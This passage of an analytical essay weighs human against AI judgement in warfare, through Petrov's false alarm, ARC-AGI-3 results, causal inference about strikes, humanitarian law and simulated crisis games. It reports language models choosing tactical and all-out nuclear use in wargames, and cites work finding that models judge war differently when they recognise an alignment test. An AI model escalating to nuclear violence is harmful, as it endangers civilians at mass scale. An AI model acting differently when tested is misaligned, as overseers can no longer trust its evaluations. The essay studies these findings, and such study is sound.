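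His military example is vehicles that carry the wounded. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical personnel and vehicles that display the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that appeared to be giving life-saving care. A vehicle giving such care serves the purpose for which states created the protection, even without the emblem. But fighters have also used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. A soldier who sees a van collecting a wounded man therefore has to consider the missing emblem, the reason the emblem exists, the local rules and the enemy's habits, and the rules don't specify how much each should count.

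Schieman has some sympathy with the obvious reply that a machine need not understand the law if it behaves lawfully, but he worries that a system trained only on examples of lawful conduct would never learn that deliberately targeting civilians is always forbidden. It would learn something close to that rule, and because its workings are opaque, nobody could be sure where the two differ. Part of this objection is weaker for current language models, since an operator can give them the text of the Convention and ask how it applies. The worry about opacity remains, because a model that states a rule correctly may still fail to follow it in an unusual case.

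Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that humans appreciate and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot, because these capacities cannot be codified. If they could be, they argue, engineers could build them into machines and probably would. Their model is the virtuous person of Aristotle's ethics, who sees what a situation calls for without consulting rules. A targeting system might correctly identify enemy combatants who are lawful to attack, yet miss the facts that make it doubtful whether anyone should attack them. They add that no developer can train a system on every factor that might affect a decision to kill.

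The argument is weakest where it moves from "uncodifiable" to "impossible for machines". Nobody can write down a complete set of rules for recognising a face, but machines recognise faces by learning from examples. No soldier has trained on every factor that might matter, so soldiers, like machines, must generalise from limited experience. Only a comparison of how well each does this could settle the matter. The comparison should use ordinary soldiers, since few people have the practical wisdom that Wood and Rebera describe.

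### The false alarm of 1983

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who insist on a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons presumably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov. Petrov was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. In September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the satellite system that watched for American missile launches. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard.

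*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) tells Petrov's story, drawing partly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. Petrov had begun a twelve-hour shift at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker near Moscow. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The system rated the warning's reliability as high. It then reported more missiles, five in all, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov's team began to panic.

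Petrov doubted the warning partly because his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack. He also did not completely trust the system, which was fairly new, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017). Nothing else confirmed the launches, including ground radar, although Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that radar would have picked up incoming missiles only minutes later, so finding nothing at first proved little. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false, but he recalled that twenty-three minutes passed before he could be sure.

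Accounts differ on how Petrov acted on that judgement. WGBH and Keating write that he did not pass the warning to his superiors, and the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that all of Petrov's protocols required him to report it. Korducki writes that he telephoned his commanders and reported a false alarm. In both versions, he declined to confirm the warning as genuine.

Petrov could neither approve a retaliatory launch nor stop one. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told Korducki that Petrov held a data-monitoring post several layers down the chain of command. Launch alerts went automatically to higher command centres, whatever he did. The leadership would first have issued a preliminary command that only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for direct evidence of nuclear explosions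 on Soviet soil before deciding to fire. False alarms were fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them. Podvig thinks nobody would have launched anything because of this one, though he credits Petrov with courage for contradicting a system the Soviets were fiercely proud of.

Petrov therefore predicted well, but he did not decide whether to use force. The episode shows a person appreciating a situation better than a machine that gave a false warning with high confidence. But it is a single case, and it became famous because he was right. An officer who dismissed a real warning for equally sensible reasons would have become an example of human error.

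### What Petrov's knowledge was worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how his reasoning could work. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

Even a very good warning system gives mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare enough. Suppose the odds of an American attack on any given night are 1 to 10,000, and the system raises the alarm in 99 per cent of real attacks and on 0.1 per cent of nights without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990, so an alarm raises the odds of an attack to 990 to 10,000, a probability of about 9 per cent.

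Then the officer notices that the warning shows only five missiles. Suppose 2 per cent of real attacks would begin with so few, and 40 per cent of false alarms would show so few. A count this low is then 20 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, so it divides the odds of an attack by 20, and the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent.

The factor of 990 comes from the warning system's record, but the factor of 20 comes from knowing what a first strike would look like. A state that attacked with five missiles would leave its enemy able to destroy it in return, so we would expect an attacker to fire hundreds. The warning system counted launches but apparently had no information about how many to expect in a first strike. Its display changed from "LAUNCH" to "MISSILE ATTACK" as the count rose, but Petrov took a count of only five as a reason to doubt the warning.

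Under the threshold formula for striking, a leader who saw a 9 per cent chance that an attack was real would retaliate only if ignoring a real attack were more than about ten times as bad as retaliating against a false one. Knowing what the number of missiles implies divides the odds of a real attack by 20, so the ratio would then have to be more than about two hundred, even though the leader's values have not changed.

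The result is sensitive to the starting odds, as the same calculation shows with more pessimistic ones.

| Odds of attack before the alarm | Probability after the alarm | Probability after seeing only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 to 100 | 91% | 33% |

An officer who thought war was very likely that autumn could have made the same observation about the five missiles and still put the chance of an attack at one in three. The factor of 20 could also go out of date. If the United States had adopted a plan to open with a few missiles against Moscow's command posts, Petrov's training would have misled him, just as an old bombing rate misleads a classifier after conditions have changed.

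A machine could do all of this arithmetic. An engineer who had thought of it could have built the expected size of an attack into the Soviet system. The hard part was seeing that the number of missiles was relevant, which is Schieman's problem again. A current language model could probably point out that the number was relevant, but that would be poor evidence that it can appreciate a novel situation, because such models have trained on text in which Petrov's story appears many times. A fair test needs situations that are new to both people and machines.

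### A test in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to such a test. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to explore, infer the rules, discover the goal and reach it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts this with the first two versions, which measured passive reasoning. The games assume only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs.

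Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The foundation's standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Scores with this harness rose quickly in 2026.

| Month (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
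| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure is from the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation published the Opus 5 score in July in *Claude Opus 5*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the Sol score, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the last score.

OpenAI objected to the conditions. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol did three times as well when it could keep its reasoning between moves and summarise older material to save space. In September the foundation added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, that allows such features, and Astra scored 99.9 per cent with it. Many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number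 came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

The standard harness is right for comparing models, but an army would presumably use a model with all its features switched on, so the higher score is a better guide to the performance it would get. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, which is higher than its best result on the standard harness. Much of the shortfall on the standard harness therefore came from losing track of what it had worked out. This bears on the older debate about human strengths, because memory seems to matter here much as Fitts and colleagues thought it did for people.

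IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November. A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although users were complaining of faults. GPT-6 Astra had already scored within a tenth of a point of that with the Provider Adapter, so the new score is a large advance only if it comes from the standard harness.

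How Astra played matters more than the last few points. Before launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra also kept notes, in a shorthand of its own, on where objects were and how they interacted. In a separate trial where it could write and run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote separate programs to find routes, to model combat and the patrols, and to check its predictions against what it observed.

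These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot reason from surprising observations to an explanation, or notice that their picture of a situation is wrong. Astra did something that works like both. It may not "really" reason abductively, but a commander who wants to know what a machine can do in an unfamiliar setting does not need to settle that question. ARC-AGI-3 results could have been cited as strong evidence for Johnson's position in March 2026, but by September they had become evidence against it.

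These games are still very different from war. ARC Prize itself says that the environments have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Each game has a goal to find, whereas a cabinet may disagree about what it is fighting for. A player learns by trying things, and Astra learned from few tries, but the officer at the checkpoint cannot fire at cars to find out which explanation is right. Petrov had no safe way to experiment either. The human baseline also comes from the general public, so it does not show whether trained officers read a battlefield better than models do.

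The four kinds of novelty help to put the result in context. An unfamiliar game is mostly a new combination of simple elements, though the player may also have to form a category for an object that behaves oddly. In a changed regime, the player must instead notice that rules which used to work have stopped working. At a checkpoint, the attackers may have changed the rules because they studied how the soldiers applied them, and may be sending false clues to hide the change. A patrol in a maze can follow a complicated route, but it does not choose the route to exploit what the player has learned.

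## Inferring the consequences of using force

If the soldiers at the checkpoint fire, the officer learns what happened next, but never what would have happened if they had waited. Commanders therefore have to infer the consequences of force, even after the event.

### What follows a strike and what it causes

A headquarters fighting an insurgency may want to know whether its air strikes reduce attacks on its troops. It can ask how often attacks follow strikes, how striking a given district would change the chance of an attack there, or whether an attack that followed a strike would have happened anyway. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, calls these questions of association, intervention and counterfactuals. The headquarters can answer the first from records alone, but for the other two it also needs a causal model, a set of assumptions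 about what influences what.

Invented figures for 200 districts show why.

| Districts | Struck | Attacks followed | Not struck | Attacks followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Calm | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

Within each group of districts, attacks were ten percentage points less common where the headquarters struck. The pooled figures make strikes look harmful, because attacks followed in half of the struck districts and in only 30 per cent of the others. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because most of the strikes went to violent districts, where attacks were likely whatever the headquarters did.

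An analyst can correct for this by comparing violent districts with violent ones and calm with calm, then weighting each group by its share of all districts. In Pearl's notation, "do(strike)" means that the headquarters strikes every district, instead of picking the ones it is worried about:

P(attack | do(strike)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

P(attack | do(no strike)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

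The strikes lowered the attack rate by ten points, although the pooled figures suggested that they had raised it by twenty.

This correction is right only if the violence came first and influenced both the choice of targets and the later attacks. If headquarters had instead chosen districts at random, and an intelligence officer had labelled them violent or calm a month after the strikes, the same numbers in the table would mean that 80 per cent of the struck districts became violent, against 20 per cent of the others. The strikes would have made districts violent, so the pooled comparison would be correct and the advice to the commander would be the opposite.

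### Who supplies the causal knowledge

Choosing between these two readings requires knowing how the headquarters picked its targets and when the officer applied the labels. A staff officer who sat in the targeting meetings knows this, but neither a person nor a machine could work it out from the table alone. An AI system could find it in the minutes and dated incident reports if it had access to them. Simpson's paradox, like Petrov's story, may appear in a language model's training text, so a better test would be whether the model identifies the problem unprompted in a headquarters' untidy records.

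A person is indispensable when the relevant knowledge was never written down. For example, a commander may favour strikes in districts where he has an informer, who also warns the troops about ambushes. The strikes would then get credit for the effect of the informer's warnings, and only people close to the commander might realise it. Officers often have such unrecorded knowledge. This advantage comes from access to information, so it would shrink if they wrote more of it down.

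During the Vietnam War, the US military used a computer to turn questionnaires about each South Vietnamese hamlet into a security score, and planners used the rounded scores in deciding where to bomb. In a 2018 article, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets whose scores fell just either side of a rounding threshold. These hamlets were similar but received different amounts of bombing. They found that bombing increased insurgent activity. They could establish this only because they knew how the computer had rounded the scores, and nobody could have learned that from figures on bombs and attacks.

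It is harder to establish whether one particular attack would have happened anyway, and even a perfect experiment would leave room for doubt. The headquarters struck 80 violent districts, and attacks followed in 48 of them. If we assume that the violence came before the strikes, we would expect attacks in 56 of these districts without strikes. The strikes may have prevented eight attacks and provoked none, or prevented 32 and provoked 24, since both give the same total. The strikes may therefore have caused anywhere from none to half of the 48 attacks. To narrow this range, an analyst needs to know how the insurgents decide, for instance from captured orders that show whether they had planned an attack before the bombs fell.

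### Foresight as a legal duty

International humanitarian law requires attackers to forecast what their attacks will cause. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts its core principles as customary law.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A building counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precautions include verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out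 to be unlawful. To fulfil each duty, attackers must establish facts, forecast consequences and make value judgements.

| Duty | Facts and forecasts | Valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the target is military, and whether hitting it would bring an advantage | How much doubt should stop an attack |
| Proportionality | The civilian harm the attack would cause, and the advantage it would bring | Whether the harm is excessive |
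| Precautions | How harm and advantage would change with another weapon, hour or target, or with a warning | How much extra risk the attackers should accept to spare civilians |

Suppose insurgents keep rockets on the ground floor of a block of flats. Planners expect a strike tonight to kill six residents, and a strike at noon tomorrow, when most people are out, to kill one. They also think there is a one-in-four chance that the insurgents will move the rockets before noon. These numbers are forecasts, and a well-tested model might produce more accurate ones than the planners did. Whether sparing five people is worth a one-in-four chance of losing the target is a question of value.

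Lawyers applying the Protocol generally judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided, not by whether their forecasts came true, so a strike that kills a family nobody could have known about may still be lawful. They disagree about how far ahead attackers must look. For example, a strike on a power station may kill nobody on the site but stop the pumps that supply a hospital with water. The longer the chain of events, the more an estimate of the harm depends on someone's causal model and the less on the known effects of a blast.

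The Protocol requires precautions from those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which lawyers usually take to mean people. But the treaty does not require planners to make every forecast themselves, and they already use software to estimate blast damage.

### Effects beyond the target

The proportionality rule weighs civilian harm against direct military advantage, so it leaves out much of what a cabinet needs to foresee. A strike may lead the enemy to escalate, turn allies against the attacker, or win a battle while undermining the war's political aim. Unlike a bomb's physical damage, these effects depend on what other people decide. Whether destroying a radar starts a wider war, for example, depends on how the opposing government interprets the loss. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives the example of attacks on a rival's battle networks, which a state has to weaken without blinding the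 rival completely. A nuclear-armed government that cannot see whether missiles are coming might assume that they are.

People have badly misjudged the effects of force beyond the battlefield. In 1956 Britain and France, acting with Israel, attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The fighting went well for them, but the British government had misjudged how the United States, its main ally, would respond. The United States opposed the operation and withheld support for the pound, and Britain agreed to a ceasefire within days. Even an accurate forecast of the fighting would have been of little use to Britain without a forecast of the American response.

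There have been too few comparable crises for statistics to help much, so decision-makers have to rely on a causal story about how governments behave. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that the worst strategic disasters have come less from irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how a war will go. It suggests using AI to explore where escalation tends to get out of control. That would help only if the AI modelled war better than the simple models it is supposed to correct.

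### The first games with language models

Researchers cannot start wars to test such inferences, so they have put language models into simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gave eight copies of one model control of eight fictional countries. Over 14 turns, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting points. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

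Even when the game began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score per turn rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent, and one reason it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." Scores sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues found these jumps hard to predict.

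The game could not show whether these models understood the consequences of force. GPT-3.5 wrote what happened as a result of each turn's actions, and fixed constants determined how an action changed a country's army or economy. Even a model that understood real wars very well would have had to play in the world that GPT-3.5 described.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues added human players. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia, and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised a US president in a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. They first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game in separate runs, each simulating a whole team's conversation.

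The models' choices overlapped broadly with those of the experts. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did; for GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets. The models' simulated discussions were less convincing, because the imaginary advisers hardly ever disagreed and the recommendations did not change measurably when the researchers described every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath.

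Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. This should have affected how dangerous the weapon seemed, but the researchers found no significant effect on the recommendations of the experts or of any model. With only 48 human teams, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The game was also designed to have no correct answer, so a difference between models and experts doesn't show which judged better.

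### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

By 2026, models could sustain much longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

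The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. They reached all-out nuclear war three times. They often reduced the level of violence, but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear pressure rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up.

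GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much more when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000, and it won three quarters of its matches. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. A safety test without a deadline could still have given a misleading impression of how GPT-5.2 would behave with one.

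The rules of the game explain some of these figures. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much more escalatory its action was, and a large enough gain won the game. A player who correctly inferred the consequences of its moves would therefore have had good reason to escalate. Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but these rules make it less surprising.

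The game also included accidents, which randomly pushed some actions up by one to three steps. Two of the three all-out wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 deliberately chose something less extreme. A LessWrong critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne included them in the models' totals. The objection is strongest for all-out war. Accidents probably explain less of the tactical nuclear use, because the models often chose very high levels of escalation on purpose.

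Payne's study had no human players, so its results cannot show that people would have done better under the same rules. He told Axios that nobody was handing a chatbot control of missile silos (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He was concerned about decision support, where models already influence what human strategists discuss.

### Where the escalation comes from

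Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to reproduce this escalation and at first could not. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The game escalated to nuclear war only when that side was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

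League and Dawson therefore suspect that a game's goals cause the escalation. The nuclear policy scholars Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training data, which they say contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and concede that they cannot distinguish between these explanations. They propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying the goals separately from the format of the moves. The answer matters for armies because a commander who asks a model for advice will nearly always give it an objective.

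*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers put each to eight models, varying which country had to decide. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

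This result is easier to reconcile with Payne's 95 per cent than it seems. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, so each contained about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. Decisions in a real game are not independent, and the rules and models differed between the two studies, but a system that rarely makes a disastrous choice can still cause disasters often if it makes many decisions.

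Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An adviser that changes its recommendation when asked the same question again is hard to trust, whatever its average tendency. Repeating the question exposes this problem but does not remove a bias that is present every time. League and Dawson therefore want to check models against an external standard, such as human play, historical cases or a mathematically optimal strategy. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances (2026)*, built around a dispute over Greenland, compares models' actions with those of states in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015.

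### Same forecast, different choice

A model can choose differently without foreseeing different consequences. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed almost all uncertainty from the decision by giving one country nuclear weapons, an opponent that could not retaliate, and guaranteed victory if it launched. Touchent presented this as an academic game, told the model that its leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, and also in Japanese, French and Portuguese.

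| Position of the nuclear-armed side | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% launched | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
| Winning anyway | 40% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

The rules stated how launching would affect the game, and they were the same in both languages. Claude apparently differed between languages in how much weight it gave the deaths, or in whether it considered them at all. In the English runs where Claude was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral vocabulary, and in 11 of the 17 where its reasoning did not. Touchent cannot say whether the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because Claude produced its reasoning and its decision together.

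The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. When Touchent explicitly told Claude to reason in English, its launch rate in the winning position rose from 40 to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. No army would want a recommendation on nuclear use to depend on such wording, but this defect is different from failing to foresee what a weapon does and needs a different remedy.

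These studies show more about what models choose than about how well they infer consequences. To test inference, researchers would need to ask models and experts what a given use of force would lead to, then compare the answers with what happened, or with good causal estimates like those from Vietnam. Models may also respond differently when they recognise a test, a problem that *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examines. Panda and Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human thinking. League and Dawson disagree because they expect people and machines to make future decisions together.

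In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, even when earlier events in the game had changed the situation. The model seemed to be reproducing history instead of reasoning counterfactually about whether Napoleon's reasons for invading still applied. League and Dawson propose starting with a scenario that matches the historical record, then changing it step by step to find the point at which a model stops following history. Researchers could give officers the same test, since officers also learn about war largely from past campaigns.

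## Anticipating what an opponent will do

An officer who has learned about war from past campaigns expects enemies to behave as they have before, and a capable enemy can exploit that expectation. Anticipating such an enemy is harder than pattern detection or extrapolation, which people often call prediction too. Pattern detection means finding a regularity in data, such as an enemy's supply convoys favouring one valley, and extrapolation means assuming that the regularity will continue. Anticipation here means predicting someone who knows that others are trying to predict him and may change his behaviour because of it.

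British defence papers have accepted since at least 2018 that machines are better than people at detecting patterns. Even a spreadsheet can extrapolate a trend. Any claim that humans are better at anticipating opponents therefore has to be about opponents who adapt. Their adaptation is an unusual form of distribution shift because the prediction itself causes it.

### Guarding two routes

Suppose an enemy sends a convoy each night along route A or route B, and a commander has one patrol, which can guard only one of them. The enemy used A on 70 per cent of past nights. Let p be the probability that the enemy uses A tonight, and q the probability that the commander guards it. The patrol intercepts the convoy when both sides pick the same route:

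P(intercept) = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

| Commander's rule | Enemy keeps to the old habit | Enemy learns the rule and adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 70% | 0% |
| Guard A on 70% of nights, at random | 58% | 30% |
| Guard each route half the time, at random | 50% | 50% |

Always guarding A looks best on the record, but once the enemy notices, every convoy takes B and the patrol catches nothing. If the commander tosses a coin, q is one half and the formula gives one half whatever the enemy does. Under any other rule, the patrol guards one of the routes on fewer than half the nights, and an enemy who works out which route that is will send convoys along it.

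Tossing the coin requires no insight into the enemy and no data. Machines are better suited to this method than people, who tend to switch too often when they try to behave randomly. In 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals with a more elaborate version of this method, approximating a strategy that no opponent could exploit. Poker has fixed rules and a known list of moves, but a real enemy may open a third route.

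Against an enemy who never adapts, the coin succeeds 20 percentage points less often than always guarding A. If a is the chance that the enemy has already noticed and switched, always guarding A succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − a), which beats the coin as long as a is below about 29 per cent. The table of past convoys does not contain a, but a commander might estimate it from other evidence, such as enemy scouts watching the patrol leave its base, and skill at reading intentions could help him do so. If he is sure that the enemy has just switched to B, he can guard B and intercept every convoy until the enemy notices again.

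The best mixture also depends on how much damage a convoy would do if it got through on each route. If a convoy on A would do twice as much damage as one on B, the commander should guard A on two nights in three, so that his expected loss is the same whichever route the enemy picks.

### Reading minds, and being misled

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others. In a well-known test, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. Most children from about the age of four say that Sally will look in the basket, because they understand that she falsely believes the marble is still there. One explanation of this ability is that people apply an informal theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Another is that they imagine themselves in the other person's position and consider what they would do.

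Imagining oneself in an enemy's position works less well the more the enemy differs from oneself. In September 1962, US intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the first missiles had already arrived. Stationing them there would have broken with Soviet practice, and the analysts thought Soviet leaders would see how dangerously the United States might react.

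An enemy can also exploit attempts to predict what he will do. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies knew that German commanders expected an invasion near Calais and thought highly of the American general George Patton. They therefore put Patton at the head of a largely fictitious army group in south-east England, and supported the story with dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents. German officers reasoned sensibly about what the Allies intended, but they relied on evidence the Allies had manufactured, and the German command kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the real landings.

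The route example shows how much deception a commander can tolerate. Suppose he guesses the right route on 80 per cent of nights when the clues are honest, but always guesses wrong when the enemy plants a false clue. If the enemy does this on a fraction d of nights, the patrol succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − d). Once d exceeds three eighths, even a commander this skilled does worse than one who tosses a coin. An enemy could also deceive a machine that learns from convoy records, by sending unimportant convoys along A for months to draw the patrol there.

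People also see intent where there is none. During the V-1 flying bomb attacks on London in 1944, some districts seemed to be hit far more than others, and many people suspected that those districts were being targeted. The actuary R. D. Clarke later divided part of south London into 576 equal squares, on which 537 bombs had fallen. If the bombs had landed at random, about 227 squares should have had no hits, 211 one hit and 99 two hits. The actual numbers were 229, 211 and 93, so the apparent clusters were about what chance would produce.

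A similar error appears in laboratory tasks where people guess which of two lights will come on next. If one light comes on at random 70 per cent of the time, the best policy is to guess it every time. Many people guess it on only about 70 per cent of trials, apparently because they are looking for a sequence, and score about 58 per cent instead of 70. If an enemy chooses his route by tossing a fair coin, seeing a false pattern does the commander no harm, because every rule for guarding the routes succeeds half the time. It harms him when the enemy works out which pattern he thinks he has found.

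### Mosul and the will to fight

Some writers argue that what matters most about an opponent or ally cannot be calculated. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, who run a British decision-support consultancy, make this case in an essay published by CEPA, a US policy institute. Their main example is the fall of Mosul in Iraq to Islamic State in 2014. They say US Central Command believed that Iraqi forces would repel an attack by a few thousand fighters, but the Iraqi troop figures included "ghost soldiers", who received half their salaries in return for not reporting for duty.

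Solly and Tarshish conclude that AI could not have prevented the disaster, because even powerful algorithms give poor results from poor data. They add that simple changes can disrupt a data-centred approach long enough to give an enemy an opening, much as a switch to route B would. They argue that experienced people can adapt by drawing on mental models built from many different encounters.

Mosul is weak evidence for that last claim, because experienced people made the estimate that failed. A program might also have helped detect the ghost soldiers by comparing the payroll with deliveries of food and fuel to find units that existed mainly on paper, if someone had collected honest delivery records.

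Ghost soldiers were probably only part of the problem, since many of the soldiers who were present did not stay to fight. Suppose an army has 20,000 soldiers on its rolls, but only half of them turn up and a fifth of those fight, which leaves 2,000. An analyst who trusts the rolls and expects 80 per cent to fight will predict 16,000, eight times the actual number. Counting the ghost soldiers doubles the estimate, and overestimating the will to fight quadruples it.

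The will to fight is hard to estimate partly because each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. A soldier who would hold a position beside a hundred comrades may run if he thinks they are about to, so a rumour can make a steady unit flee within hours. After Mosul fell, James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, called the will to fight an imponderable. US officials went on to overestimate the Afghan army in 2021 and underestimate Ukraine's in 2022, when many expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had correctly predicted the Russian invasion, so they judged Moscow's intentions better than Ukraine's resolve. This record supports the view that nobody can reliably calculate the will to fight, but not the view that people can sense it where machines can't.

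### Whether surprise can be calculated

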